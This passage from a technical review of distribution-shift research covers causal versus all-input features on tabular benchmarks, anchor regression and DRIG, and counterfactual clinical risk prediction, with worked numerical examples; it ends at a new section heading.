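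| Unemployment | Level of education | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Public health coverage | Disability status | 19 | 16 | 8 | – |
| Voting | Region of the US | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| ASSISTments (pupils' answers in an online tutor) | School | 15 | 13 | 9 | – |

For income, the strict rule for causal inputs keeps only age, sex, race and place of birth. Education and occupation count as arguably causal because income may also affect them, since people need money to study and those with other income may choose different jobs. Predicting income without education or occupation is much harder, so the arguably causal set gives a fairer test of causal features.

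### Training and comparing the models

For each task and each set of inputs, Nastl and Hardt followed the same procedure:

1. Hold out one or more environments, such as New England in the income task, and split the remaining data into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.
2. Train many kinds of model, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. Try 50 settings for each and keep the one with the best validation accuracy.
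3. Measure the accuracy of each chosen model on test data from the training environments and from the held-out ones.
4. For each set of inputs, discard any model that another model with the same inputs beats on both measures.

The validation data in step 2 come only from the training environments, so no information from the new environment affects the settings. Methods that compare environments need at least two with enough data, and only eight of the tasks have that. Nastl and Hardt trained 23 kinds of model on those eight tasks, including invariant risk minimisation and four other causally motivated methods. They trained 12 kinds on the other eight. The main comparison used about 42,000 models.

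### What they found

On all 16 tasks, models trained on all inputs had the highest accuracy, or tied for it within the margin of error, in both the training and the new environments. Models trained on the arguably causal inputs matched or beat those trained on the causal inputs, again allowing for the margin of error. On seven tasks, the models trained on causal inputs did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

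The size of the difference varied greatly between tasks. Accuracy in New England ranged from roughly 60% for the weakest predictor to 80% for the best in the income task, from about 95% to 96% in the unemployment task, and from about 82.5% to 83.5% in the diabetes task. These ranges include a predictor that gives everyone the same answer. Most people don't have diabetes, so even the best model could improve on that answer by only about a point. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people with and without the disease, is more informative here, but it reached only about 55%, compared with 50% for the constant answer. The ranking held under this measure too, but the diabetes task is weak evidence about causal features because every model is nearly uninformative on it.

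Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, worked with eight of the same tasks and the same groups of inputs. They report average accuracies over five random choices of settings:

| Method | New environments, causal inputs (%) | New environments, arguably causal (%) | New environments, all inputs (%) | Training environments, all inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 85.2 |
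| Simple neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 83.6 |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's error) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 | 78.4 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 71.2 |
| VREx (penalises unequal errors across environments) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 59.7 |

For XGBoost, the best method, nearly all the improvement comes from adding the arguably causal inputs. The remaining inputs add only 0.3 points, and for three of the other four methods they slightly reduce accuracy. The evidence against the strict causal set is therefore much stronger than the evidence against a set that also includes the arguably causal inputs.

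Nastl and Hardt also did not find that models with causal inputs lose less accuracy in a new environment. On seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all inputs than with causal inputs. Hospital mortality was the only task where the drop was smaller with causal inputs, and there the model predicted that everyone would survive. In Reddy and colleagues' averages, XGBoost loses 11.3 points with causal inputs and 8.2 with all inputs.

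The most surprising result was that adding anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment on all five tasks that had them, even though anti-causal inputs alone predicted no better than a constant answer in the training environments. On two of those tasks, anti-causal inputs alone also did extremely badly in the new environment.

Neither the special causal methods nor the algorithms that search for causes in the data ever improved on standard models trained on arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction, the subset test, was practical on six tasks. It found no stable subset on four of them and no causes on a fifth. On the sixth, unemployment, it returned two supposed causes, but one was a record of recent work, which Nastl and Hardt regard as an effect of unemployment.

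They also checked whether mistakes in sorting the inputs could explain the results. They removed causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the arguably causal set and, on 14 tasks, tried 500 random subsets of all the inputs. Subsets beat the full set only on the ASSISTments task, and all of those subsets lacked the column for the skill that a problem tests, such as rounding. The skill plainly affects whether a pupil answers correctly, so removing a cause improved accuracy here. The mix of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones, which may explain why what a model learned about skills did not carry over.

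Nastl and Hardt suggest one reason why using all the features works. If environments contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best predictor in one is the best in all. This kind of change, called covariate shift, is more plausible when the table describes each person in detail. With few features, people who look alike in the data may differ in ways that affect the outcome, and the mix of those differences can change from place to place.

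### Were the causal inputs stable?

In theory, causal features predict stably only under certain conditions, and Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the 16 tasks violate them. They examined Nastl and Hardt's measurements of concept shift (a change in the relation between inputs and outcome) for income, public coverage and voting, three tasks with especially large gaps between models using causal inputs and models using all inputs. Many of the inputs labelled causal had the largest shifts. These included place of birth and race as predictors of income, and age and two kinds of disability as predictors of public coverage. Many inputs outside the causal groups shifted little or not at all.

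Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or unrecorded confounders disturb the relations. Invariant causal prediction found no stable subset on four tasks, which suggests the same thing, although with very large samples a test can reject a relation that differs only trivially between environments. The choice of environments is also a problem. In the hypertension task, body-mass index separates the environments, and excess weight raises blood pressure. If the inputs don't capture weight fully, the environment acts directly on the outcome, which violates an assumption of the theory. In the public coverage task, the column for difficulty seeing is the same for everyone without a disability, so it can't be equally predictive in both groups.

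However, a shift in one input's relation to the outcome does not prove that the causal mechanism changed. Suppose Y = A + B + noise, and B tends to equal 0.5·A in one environment and −0.5·A in another. A regression of Y on A alone has a slope of 1.5 in the first and 0.5 in the second, even though the equation for Y is the same in both. The theory is that Y's relation to *all* its causes together is stable, and measurements taken one input at a time can't test that.

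Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation. They generated data from

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is a single input labelled causal, r is a group of inputs labelled non-causal and s controls the shift. In training, s = 1. When s was also 1 in the test, a regression on all inputs did better, and when s was −1, the regression on x alone did better. If the inputs are independent with mean zero and there is plenty of data, the switch occurs at s = 0.5. The non-causal inputs must therefore lose more than half their effect before it pays to leave them out.

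The simulation shows that discarding unstable inputs helps, whatever their causal role. Read as a structural causal model, the equation makes r a cause of y just as much as x, and if x's coefficient had changed sign instead, leaving out x would have been the better choice. The simulation doesn't show whether non-causal inputs are usually the unstable ones. Machlanski and colleagues report that in the real tasks, non-causal inputs often were not the unstable ones.

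In defending the theory, they concede that models using all the inputs predict better on these tasks, that datasets rarely record every cause, and that non-causal relations can be stable across the environments that matter. Someone choosing inputs for a real model would then have little reason to start by discarding the non-causal ones.

### Hidden confounders and their stand-ins

Reddy and colleagues offer the more specific explanation that environments differ in the distribution of a hidden confounder. They illustrate it with a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Y rises with X in every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. Invariant risk minimisation, VREx and Group DRO also get the direction of the relationship wrong.

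A hypothetical example with hospitals shows the mechanism. Let U be the severity of an illness, X the dose of a drug and Y a recovery score, with

X = U + noise and Y = X − 2U + noise,

where both noise terms have variance 1. One more unit of the drug improves recovery by one point, but sicker patients receive higher doses and recover less well. For simplicity, suppose severity is the same for everyone in a hospital: 0, 3 and 6 in three training hospitals of equal size, and 9 in a new one. Nobody has recorded it.

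A line fitted to all the training data has a slope of −0.71, as if the drug were harmful. No single line is best in every hospital, since the best prediction is X in the first, X − 6 in the second and X − 12 in the third. There is no invariant linear relation between dose and recovery for a method to find. With unlimited training data, the errors in the new hospital are as follows:

| Predictor | Mean squared error in the new hospital |
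|---|---|
| Dose, with its true effect of +1 and a fitted constant | 145 |
| Dose, with the fitted slope of −0.71 | 6.9 |
| Dose and a noisy measure of severity (noise variance 1) | 3.6 |
| Dose and the hospital's average dose | 1 |
| Dose and severity itself | 1 |

The line with the wrong sign predicts far better than the line with the true effect, because the dose indicates how ill the patient is. This works as long as doctors in the new hospital choose doses in the same way, but the line would be a terrible guide to whether to prescribe the drug.

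The noisy measure of severity is a stand-in for the confounder. It might be a lab result that affects neither the dose nor the recovery, so a rule that keeps only causes would discard it. But including it nearly halves the error because it shows which part of the variation in recovery comes from severity. The hospital's average dose reduces the error even more in this example, and computing it requires only unlabelled records from the new hospital. In Reddy and colleagues' version, severity would also vary within each hospital, so hospital averages would help less and a stand-in for each patient would add more.

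Nastl and Hardt's own experiments show signs of this effect. They removed non-causal inputs one at a time, and accuracy in the new environment fell significantly when they left out marital status or employer insurance in the income task, state of residence in the hypertension task, or the hospital in the sepsis task. They suggest that these inputs carry information about economic circumstances or the mix of patients, which the tables do not record directly.

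Reddy and colleagues' general theory is less convincing. Their main theorem for hidden confounders equates the information that predictions carry about the outcome with the information that the inputs carry about it *within* each environment, minus whatever the predictor fails to use. From this they conclude that models should learn a separate relation for each environment. But differences *between* environments can also be informative. If severity differed far more between the three hospitals, the dose alone would reveal which hospital a patient was in, and so roughly how well the patient would recover. This would add 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) that the theorem leaves out, so the equality can't hold in general.

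Their evidence that hidden confounders shift in the real tasks has a similar weakness. They estimate how much information the environment adds about the outcome once the inputs are known, and report values of about 2 for seven of the eight tasks. This quantity can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome, so the estimates must be badly inflated. They also asked the language model GPT-4o what the confounders might be, so their list contains only hypotheses. The example and the effect of removing single inputs are better reasons to take the explanation seriously.

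Reddy and colleagues accept even more of the original finding than Machlanski and colleagues do. They reproduce it and recommend adding informative inputs that are not causes. They still use the causal graph to explain why those inputs help, and the graph could also guide the choice of what to measure next.

### Benchmarks without harmful reversals

A test can reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation only if the correlation fails in the test data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks do not meet this requirement.

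Their title refers to a pattern that appears when researchers plot many models as points, with accuracy in the training environments on one axis and accuracy in a new environment on the other. The points often lie close to a rising line, so models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new one. *Accuracy on the Line*, the paper that gave the pattern its name, found it in satellite images, wildlife photographs and variants of two standard image collections. Many researchers took it as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare.

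Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift does expose reliance on non-causal correlations. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes these conditions in words: the correlation must reverse in the new environment or become weak enough relative to the noise. The strong rising line then disappears.

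Colored MNIST meets this condition by design when the environment with reversed colours is held out, but a full reversal isn't necessary. If colour agreed with the label in 60% of test images, a colour rule would be more accurate than a shape rule in training but less accurate in the test. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that much also depends on the training data. Adding an environment with 70% agreement still left a large gap between typical accuracy and accuracy in the reversed environment, while adding one in which the correlation was already reversed made the gap much smaller.

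Salaudeen and colleagues applied their test to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, another widely used collection, and most of them showed accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the work, reports that they also found spurious correlations to be a concern in Civil Comments, a collection of two million comments from news sites. The article also gives the example of a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that learned to look for the tube could miss the condition in patients who had not yet been treated.

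The chest tube example shows that harmful correlations occur in real data, but neither it nor the audit shows how common they are. Benchmarks that qualify only if relying on the spurious correlation does harm are suitable for comparing remedies, but not for estimating how often people need them. If the pattern in existing benchmarks also holds where people use their models, ordinary training is the right choice there. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that ordinary training often achieves the highest accuracy on those existing benchmarks.

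A suitable test also does not guarantee that causal or other special methods will do well. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data and reversed them in the test. Special methods significantly beat ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than a model trained on data without it. Different benchmarks can also favour different methods. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared published results on image collections built to contain misleading clues. Accuracies on the popular Waterbirds and CelebA benchmarks were only mildly correlated, and methods that did well on Waterbirds tended to do worse on a third benchmark, NICO++.

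### What an average can hide

A benchmark can show accuracy in new environments rising with accuracy in the training environments, even if the more accurate models do worse on some cases. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time in the training environments and model B 90%. In the new environment, A is right 70% of the time on each half of the cases, while B is right 90% of the time on one half and 60% on the other. B's average of 75% is higher than A's, so the benchmark shows no problem, even though B is worse on half of the cases.

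In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups with OODSelect, a procedure that uses gradients to find subsets of the new environment's examples on which accuracy on the line breaks down. They found these subsets across widely used benchmarks. They report that the subsets sometimes made up more than half of the standard test set, and that within them, higher accuracy in the training environments predicted lower accuracy in the new one.

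A search that selects examples by how models perform on them will always find some on which the better models do worse, if only through chance or wrong labels. Chance and wrong labels are unlikely to explain all the subsets, given their size and the finding that the examples in a subset were similar in meaning. But the result doesn't identify the cause of the failures, and a user can't tell in advance from the search alone whether a new case belongs to such a group.

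In the 16 tabular tasks, a model that uses all inputs can have higher overall accuracy but lower accuracy for some group of people. This possibility gives no reason to expect that a model restricted to causal inputs would serve that group better. The averages are still correct, and they are what matters to someone who cares about the total number of errors.

### The burden of proof

Nastl and Hardt conclude that "the burden of proof is on proponents of causal techniques" to provide real datasets where those techniques succeed. Proponents still have that burden for tables like these. Machlanski and colleagues support their case with a simulation, Reddy and colleagues' real data confirm the original result, and Salaudeen and colleagues mainly show which tests would be informative. None of them presents a real table on which hand-picked causes predict better in a new environment than all the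 inputs do.

Judging by the replies, such a demonstration would require researchers to record the main causes, or good stand-ins for those they can't record, and choose the inputs before seeing the new environment. They would also need a shift that damages a non-causal correlation. The conference version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Nastl and Hardt themselves suggest two hospital tasks, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital and predicting deaths after a change in the clinical record system.

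The shift would probably have to be large. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, which shifted different parts of a causal graph by increasing amounts, using all inputs gave the best predictions in nearly every case. Using only causal inputs worked better only when the shift was strong and affected the anti-causal inputs alone. Discarding non-causal inputs therefore requires a specific reason to expect such a shift. A benchmark average doesn't justify using every input in a hospital unless there is also reason to think that no input there will behave like the chest tube.

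## Anchor regression: protection against shifts of limited size

A purely causal predictor guards against changes of any size in the inputs, but it can lose accuracy, as it did on the 16 tabular tasks. Ordinary regression offers no protection beyond the variation in its training data. Most real changes go beyond that variation but are limited in size. For example, next winter may be colder than the last one, but not by 50 degrees. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) propose a linear method for such changes, in which the user sets the size of the shift to protect against.

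### Splitting the error in two

An *anchor* is a recorded variable that may affect the inputs, the outcome or hidden variables, though none of them affects it. Examples are the date of a measurement and the laboratory batch a sample came from. An anchor with a few discrete values labels the environments. The analyst needs the anchor only for training, because predictions use the inputs alone.

For inputs X, outcome Y and coefficients b, the residual is Y − Xb. Let P_A(Y − Xb) be the part of the residual that a linear function of the anchor can predict. When the anchor labels environments, this is the average residual in each environment. With all variables centred at zero, anchor regression chooses b to minimise

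E[(Y − Xb − P_A(Y − Xb))²] + γ · E[(P_A(Y − Xb))²].

The first term measures errors within environments, and the second measures how far off the model is on average in each one. The weight γ (gamma) connects three familiar methods:

- With γ = 0, the second term disappears. The result is the same as removing the anchor's influence from X and Y and running a regression on what remains.
- With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the mean squared error, so this is ordinary regression.
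- As γ goes to infinity, the result approaches the instrumental-variables estimate, a standard tool in economics that uses only the variation in X and Y that comes from the anchor. This estimate equals the causal effect if the anchor influences Y only through X, has no connection with the hidden confounders, and moves the inputs in enough different ways.

To fit an anchor regression, the analyst multiplies each environment's average X and average Y by √γ, leaves the deviations from those averages unchanged, and runs an ordinary regression on the altered data. When γ is above 1, this exaggerates the differences between environments in the training data.

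### What a given γ protects against

Suppose a future change pushes each variable by some amount, and let the vector v list these pushes. The matrix M records how strongly the anchor pushes each variable in training. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for every b, the objective above equals the largest mean squared error over all pushes that satisfy

vvᵀ ⪯ γ · M · E[AAᵀ] · Mᵀ.

The symbol ⪯ means that in every direction, the squared push is at most γ times the mean squared push from the anchor in training. Anchor regression therefore has the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to √γ times the typical size seen in training, in the directions the anchor moved the data. The theorem assumes linear equations, shifts that add to the variables, and noise that behaves as it did in training.

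One of their examples has a single binary anchor. A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, H is a hidden confounder, and

X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise,

where H and both noise terms have variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1. The residual is

Y − bX = (1 − b)·A + (3 − b)·H + (1 − b)·(noise in X) + (noise in Y).

Only the first term depends on the anchor, so the objective is γ(1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1, and the best coefficient is b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). If a future change replaces A with a fixed shift t, the mean squared error is the same expression with t² in place of γ:

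| Shift t in the new environment | γ = 0 (b = 2) | γ = 1, ordinary regression (b = 1.67) | γ = 5 (b = 1.29) | γ → ∞, causal effect (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 (as in training) | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 1.8 | 6.24 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.00 |
| 2.24 (√5) | 8.00 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 19.00 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

Raising γ from 1 to 5 increases the error from 3.22 to 4.02 when nothing shifts, but the error then grows much more slowly as the shift gets larger. The model with γ = 5 has a lower error than ordinary regression once the shift exceeds about 1.5, and a lower error than the causal coefficient until the shift reaches about 3.5.

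The method is also useful for minimizing average error. If t varies from one occasion to the next, the average error depends only on the average of t². Setting γ = 5 therefore gives the lowest average error when t² averages 5, even if t² is sometimes much larger.

### Shifts in hidden variables

The causal coefficient is safe in this example because the shift acts only on X. Suppose the anchor moves the hidden confounder instead, so that H = A + noise and X = H + noise, with the equation for Y unchanged. If H then shifts by t, the causal coefficient has an error of 5 + 4t². Anchor regression with γ = 5 has an error of about 4.02 + 0.08t². At t = 2.24, the error is 25 for the causal coefficient and 4.43 for anchor regression.

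The coefficient with γ = 5 is now 2.71, and it approaches 3 as γ increases, although the true effect is still 1. X indicates the level of the hidden variable, as the drug doses did in the previous section. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report the same pattern in an example where the causal coefficient did worse than ordinary regression at every size of shift in the confounder. A large γ therefore brings the coefficient close to the causal effect only under the conditions for instrumental variables, but the guarantee about prediction holds without them.

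### A test on bicycle rentals

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. The model predicted the square root of the count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. They used the day as the anchor because rentals vary greatly between days for reasons that the weather doesn't explain. They split the data into five consecutive blocks and tested on each block after training on the other four.

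They then averaged the squared error within each day and compared percentiles of these daily errors. For the 90th percentile, a bad day but not the worst, the best γ was about 2, and the error was about 10% lower than with ordinary regression. For the 5th percentile, a very good day, the best γ was about 0.35. These results show the predicted trade-off on real data, but the gain is modest and probably a little optimistic, since they identified the best γ from errors on the test blocks.

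### Using changes in variance

Anchor regression responds only to differences in averages. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend it to differences in variance with a method called DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients). Let R^e(b) be the mean squared error in environment e, and let ω^e be weights that add up to 1. DRIG minimises

min_e R^e(b) + γ · Σ_e ω^e (R^e(b) − min_e R^e(b)).

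The first term is the error in the environment where the model does best, and the second penalises extra error in the other environments. Setting γ = 1 again gives ordinary regression on the pooled data, and γ = 0 gives ordinary regression on the best environment alone. The theory assumes a reference environment in which the disturbances to all the variables are smallest, such as one with no experimental intervention.

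Unlike anchor regression, DRIG can use differences in variance between environments. Suppose that, in the example above, A is absent, X has the same average in two environments of equal size, and X has extra noise of variance 2 in one of them. The average residual is then zero in both environments for every b. γ therefore has no effect on anchor regression, which returns the ordinary coefficient, 1.67. DRIG's objective is the same function of b and γ as in the original example, so γ = 5 gives a coefficient of 1.29 and the same protection as before.

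When the reference environment is unshifted, DRIG protects against every shift that anchor regression does, and usually against more. Anchor regression compares only the environments' averages, so it can detect at most two directions of shift from two environments. DRIG can detect all directions at once from an environment that adds noise to every variable. However, this protection depends on the reference environment. In the original example, where A is +1 or −1, the two environments have equal errors for every b, so the penalty is zero. DRIG then returns the ordinary coefficient whatever γ is, unless the analyst first subtracts one environment's averages from all the data.

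Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on measurements of gene activity in single human cells. They predicted the activity of one of the ten most active genes from that of the other nine. The training data had 11,485 cells without any intervention and ten further environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with an intervention on one of the ten genes. Hundreds of other environments had interventions on genes outside the model. For testing, they kept the 50 of these on which ordinary regression, fitted to the cells without interventions, did worst.

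DRIG's worst error across these 50 environments fell as γ increased and levelled off above about 5. Anchor regression also improved with γ, but its worst-case error was generally larger. Both did better than group DRO, the worst-group method from the tabular comparison, which can't be adjusted to protect against larger shifts. The environments were selected because ordinary regression does badly in them, which makes any alternative look better than ordinary regression, so the comparison between DRIG and anchor regression is more informative. The test also doesn't measure how much this protection increases error in the excluded environments.

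The second test used intensive-care records to predict a patient's average heart rate between 48 and 72 hours after admission from 31 measurements and personal details. Training used 784 patients from hospitals in four regions of the United States, and testing used 67 patients from a hospital in Boston. DRIG had a lower error than anchor regression and group DRO, neither of which improved on ordinary regression with pooled data. The data did not satisfy the assumption about a reference environment, so DRIG did well outside the conditions of its theorem. But the test included only 67 patients from one hospital, so it is weak evidence of how DRIG would do in others.

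### Directions that training never covered

These guarantees cover only shifts in directions in which the training environments differ. If every training hospital has patients of similar age, the data can't show how the model's errors would change with much older patients. A larger γ doesn't help, because it multiplies a difference of zero.

*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) studies the best possible guarantee in this situation. In its model, the inputs shift between environments, a hidden confounder may link the inputs to Y, and neither Y nor the confounder shifts directly. The training data then determine the causal effect only along the directions in which the inputs shifted between training environments.

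Suppose the training environments shift X1 but never X2. Part of the correlation between X2 and Y may come from the confounder, so many values of X2's true effect fit the data equally well. Say the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, and a model gives X2 a weight of 0.5 because this improves its training accuracy. If X2 later shifts by t and the true effect is −1, the squared error rises by as much as (1 + 0.5)²·t² = 2.25t², the worst case for this model. If the model gave X2 no weight, the error would rise by at most t².

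The general formula has the same structure. The worst-case error of a model b, over all the causal effects that fit the training data, is

R⁰(b) + γ · (added error from shifts in seen directions) + γ′ · (K + ‖b_unseen‖)².

Here R⁰ is the error in an unshifted reference environment, γ′ is the squared size of the largest shift in unseen directions, ‖b_unseen‖ is the size of the model's weights in those directions, and K is an upper limit on the part of the causal effect that the data leave undetermined. The user has to supply K, because without a limit the worst-case error is infinite.

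When shifts occur only in seen directions, the lowest achievable worst-case error levels off as the shifts get stronger. When they occur in unseen directions, it keeps growing in proportion to γ′, whatever method is used. The best model gives the unseen directions some weight when γ′ is small, because they still help under a mild shift, and no weight once γ′ is large enough. Anchor regression is close to the best possible when shifts in unseen directions are tiny, but falls well short of it when they are large.

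Kostin and colleagues tested this on gene data from the same source as DRIG's. They chose 28 target genes and predicted each from the three genes most correlated with it. The training data included cells without interventions and cells in which experimenters had switched off one of the three input genes. The test data mixed cells with the same gene switched off and cells with a different input gene switched off, in varying proportions. They averaged the results over the 28 targets and three choices of training intervention.

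When all the test cells had the intervention seen in training, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. Once the test included new interventions, both did worse than ordinary regression. The predictor that minimises the formula above did better than all three in those tests, by a margin that grew with the share of new interventions. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger.

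This seems to conflict with the DRIG experiment, where the test interventions were also new. The difference probably comes from the training data. Shen and colleagues trained on interventions on all ten of their genes, and an intervention on another gene changes those ten partly in ways the training data already covered. Kostin and colleagues trained with an intervention on only one of the three inputs. If this explanation is right, the variety of the training environments matters more than the choice between anchor regression and DRIG.

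### Choosing γ without knowing the future

The theorem lets an expert choose γ from the size of the shifts they expect. If they expect shifts up to twice as large as those between past environments, they should choose γ = 4. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also prove that if all the variables follow a joint normal distribution, each γ minimises a particular percentile of the error across values of the anchor. The 90th percentile corresponds to γ = 2.7 and the 95th to γ = 3.8. The researchers advise against relying on this rule for real data, which are rarely normal.

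They recommend cross-validation with whole environments held out:

1. Choose a percentile that reflects how much bad cases matter, such as the 90th.
2. Split the data so that each environment is entirely in the training part or entirely in the test part.
3. Fit the model for a range of γ values and compute the chosen percentile of the error across the held-out environments.
4. Repeat for other splits, average the results and keep the γ with the lowest average.

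This assumes that future environments will differ from past ones about as much as past ones differ from each other. It also needs many environments. The bicycle data cover 731 days, which is enough to estimate a 90th percentile, but four regions would be too few.

An approximate choice of γ may be enough. In the binary example, if the squared shift turns out to be 5, the best possible error is 4.43. Choosing γ = 10 gives 4.53 and γ = 2.5 gives 4.60, while ordinary regression gives 5.44. The levelling-off in the single-cell test also suggests that γ need not be exact, although Shen and colleagues note that it can still matter a great deal for a particular new environment.

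Comparing the coefficients at γ = 0 and at a very large γ can also show whether the choice of γ matters. If they are the same, every value in between gives the same coefficients too. Under some further conditions, these coefficients are also causal effects. Rothenhäusler and colleagues used a weaker version of this check on gene activity in 13 human tissues. They ranked associations between genes by how large the coefficients remained for all γ between 0 and 1. The top associations in one tissue reappeared in other tissues more often than those found by a standard regression method.

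Unlabelled data from the new environment are more useful than any of these rules. A hospital often has measurements from new patients before it knows their outcomes. Shen and colleagues use such data to set γ and the environment weights so that the shifts the method protects against match the changes in the inputs. In the single-cell test, a version that also used a few labelled cells from the new environments did better than every method restricted to training data. Its most flexible form also beat a regression fitted only to those labelled cells, though its advantage shrank as the number of labelled cells grew.

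The user can also check the new inputs for shifts in directions that the training environments never covered. No choice of γ can correct for such shifts, so the user then needs outside knowledge about the effects of those inputs. Kostin and colleagues assume only a limit on the size of these effects. Concurrent work by Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim derives comparable bounds from assumptions about the causal graph.

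## Clinical risk models when treatment practice changes

Hospital records show what happened to patients after doctors treated them. A model trained on these records to predict deaths therefore learns patterns that depend on how doctors treated patients as well as on the disease. If treatment habits change, its predictions can be badly wrong even though the disease is the same. One causal remedy is to predict the outcome under a stated treatment plan. Another is to mark on a causal graph what may differ between hospitals and make predictions that don't depend on it. Both need assumptions that can't be confirmed from the records.

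### The asthma rule

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat those at high risk and send the others home. One model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. These patients did die less often, because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care, where they received more aggressive treatment. Schulam and Saria (2017) use the case to motivate their method in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*.

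As an invented example, suppose that without intensive care 20% of asthma patients and 10% of other patients would die, and that intensive care cuts both risks by three quarters. If 90% of asthma patients and 10% of the others receive it, 6.5% of the asthma patients die, compared with about 9.3% of the others. A model that predicts these figures will be accurate on new records from the same hospital. But if the hospital starts using the model to decide whom to send home, it will send asthma patients home first, and without intensive care 20% of them will die.

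Caruana (2022) considers the original pneumonia model suitable for health insurers, who want to predict patients' outcomes under usual care, but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. The model also rated patients with a history of heart disease or chest pain as lower risk.

Researchers noticed the asthma pattern because one of the models was made of readable rules. Caruana (2017) suspects that a neural network trained for the same task had also learned it, and points out that removing this pattern would leave any others nobody had noticed. The hospital could not ethically collect better data by withholding treatment from asthma patients.

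### Predicting the outcome under a stated plan

Schulam and Saria propose to predict Y[a], the outcome a patient would have under treatment a. For a decision about sending someone home, the relevant quantity is the outcome with no treatment. Let X be the patient's recorded features and A the treatment the patient actually received. Then

P(Y[a] | X) = P(Y | A = a, X)

under two assumptions. The first, called *consistency*, is that a patient who received treatment a has the outcome Y[a]. The other is that X contains every variable that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, so there is no hidden confounder.

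The assumption about confounders is the most likely to fail. In the example above, 10% of asthma patients did not go to intensive care. If they were a random sample of asthma patients, 20% of them would die, which is the correct risk for all asthma patients without intensive care. But suppose doctors kept out only those who looked well, and 8% of them died. If the records don't include how patients looked, the formula gives a risk of 8%, and asthma again appears to be protective.

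Real patients receive several treatments at irregular times, and each result affects the next decision. Schulam and Saria's model, the counterfactual Gaussian process, handles this as follows:

1. List each patient's measurements and treatments with their times.
2. Model the measurements as a smooth random curve (a Gaussian process) to which each treatment adds an effect. Model separately when events occur and which treatment doctors choose, given the patient's history.
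3. Fit these parts together to all the records.
4. To make a prediction, keep the model of the measurements, insert the planned treatments, and compute the future curve.

The assumption about confounders is stricter here, because both the choice and the timing of treatment must depend only on the recorded history. The timing of measurements must also carry no information beyond that history. This assumption fails if, for example, a nurse orders a blood test because a patient looks pale and the paleness is not recorded. No statistical test can check these assumptions.

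Schulam and Saria tested the method on simulated patients with a health marker recorded over 24 hours. At hour 12 the models predicted how low the marker would fall by hour 24. The ordinary model had the same form as the counterfactual one but averaged over the treatments that usually followed. Both models trained on data from three treatment policies, A, B and C, and then assessed the same patients. Only policies A and B satisfied the assumptions.

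| Training policy | Agreement with ranking under A, ordinary | Agreement with ranking under A, counterfactual | AUC, ordinary | AUC, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.872 |
| B | 0.857 | 0.998 | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| C | 0.640 | 0.562 | 0.806 | 0.829 |

Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical. AUC is the probability that a model gives an at-risk patient a higher score than one who isn't at risk, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A τ of 0.857 means the ordinary model reversed the order of about 7% of pairs of patients because it had learned from a hospital with a different policy. The counterfactual model reversed about 0.1%. Under policy C, the counterfactual model reversed about 22%, more than the ordinary model's 18%, although its AUC was still higher.

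The simulation gave the method an advantage, because the model had the same mathematical form as the program that generated the data. Schulam and Saria also fitted the model to records of 428 intensive-care patients with signs of kidney failure, to predict creatinine, a waste product that dialysis removes. Including the effects of dialysis reduced the average error over the next 24 hours from about 0.46 to 0.39. This error was measured under the treatment patients actually received. Checking the predictions for other treatment plans would require an experiment.

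### Carrying a result to a new population

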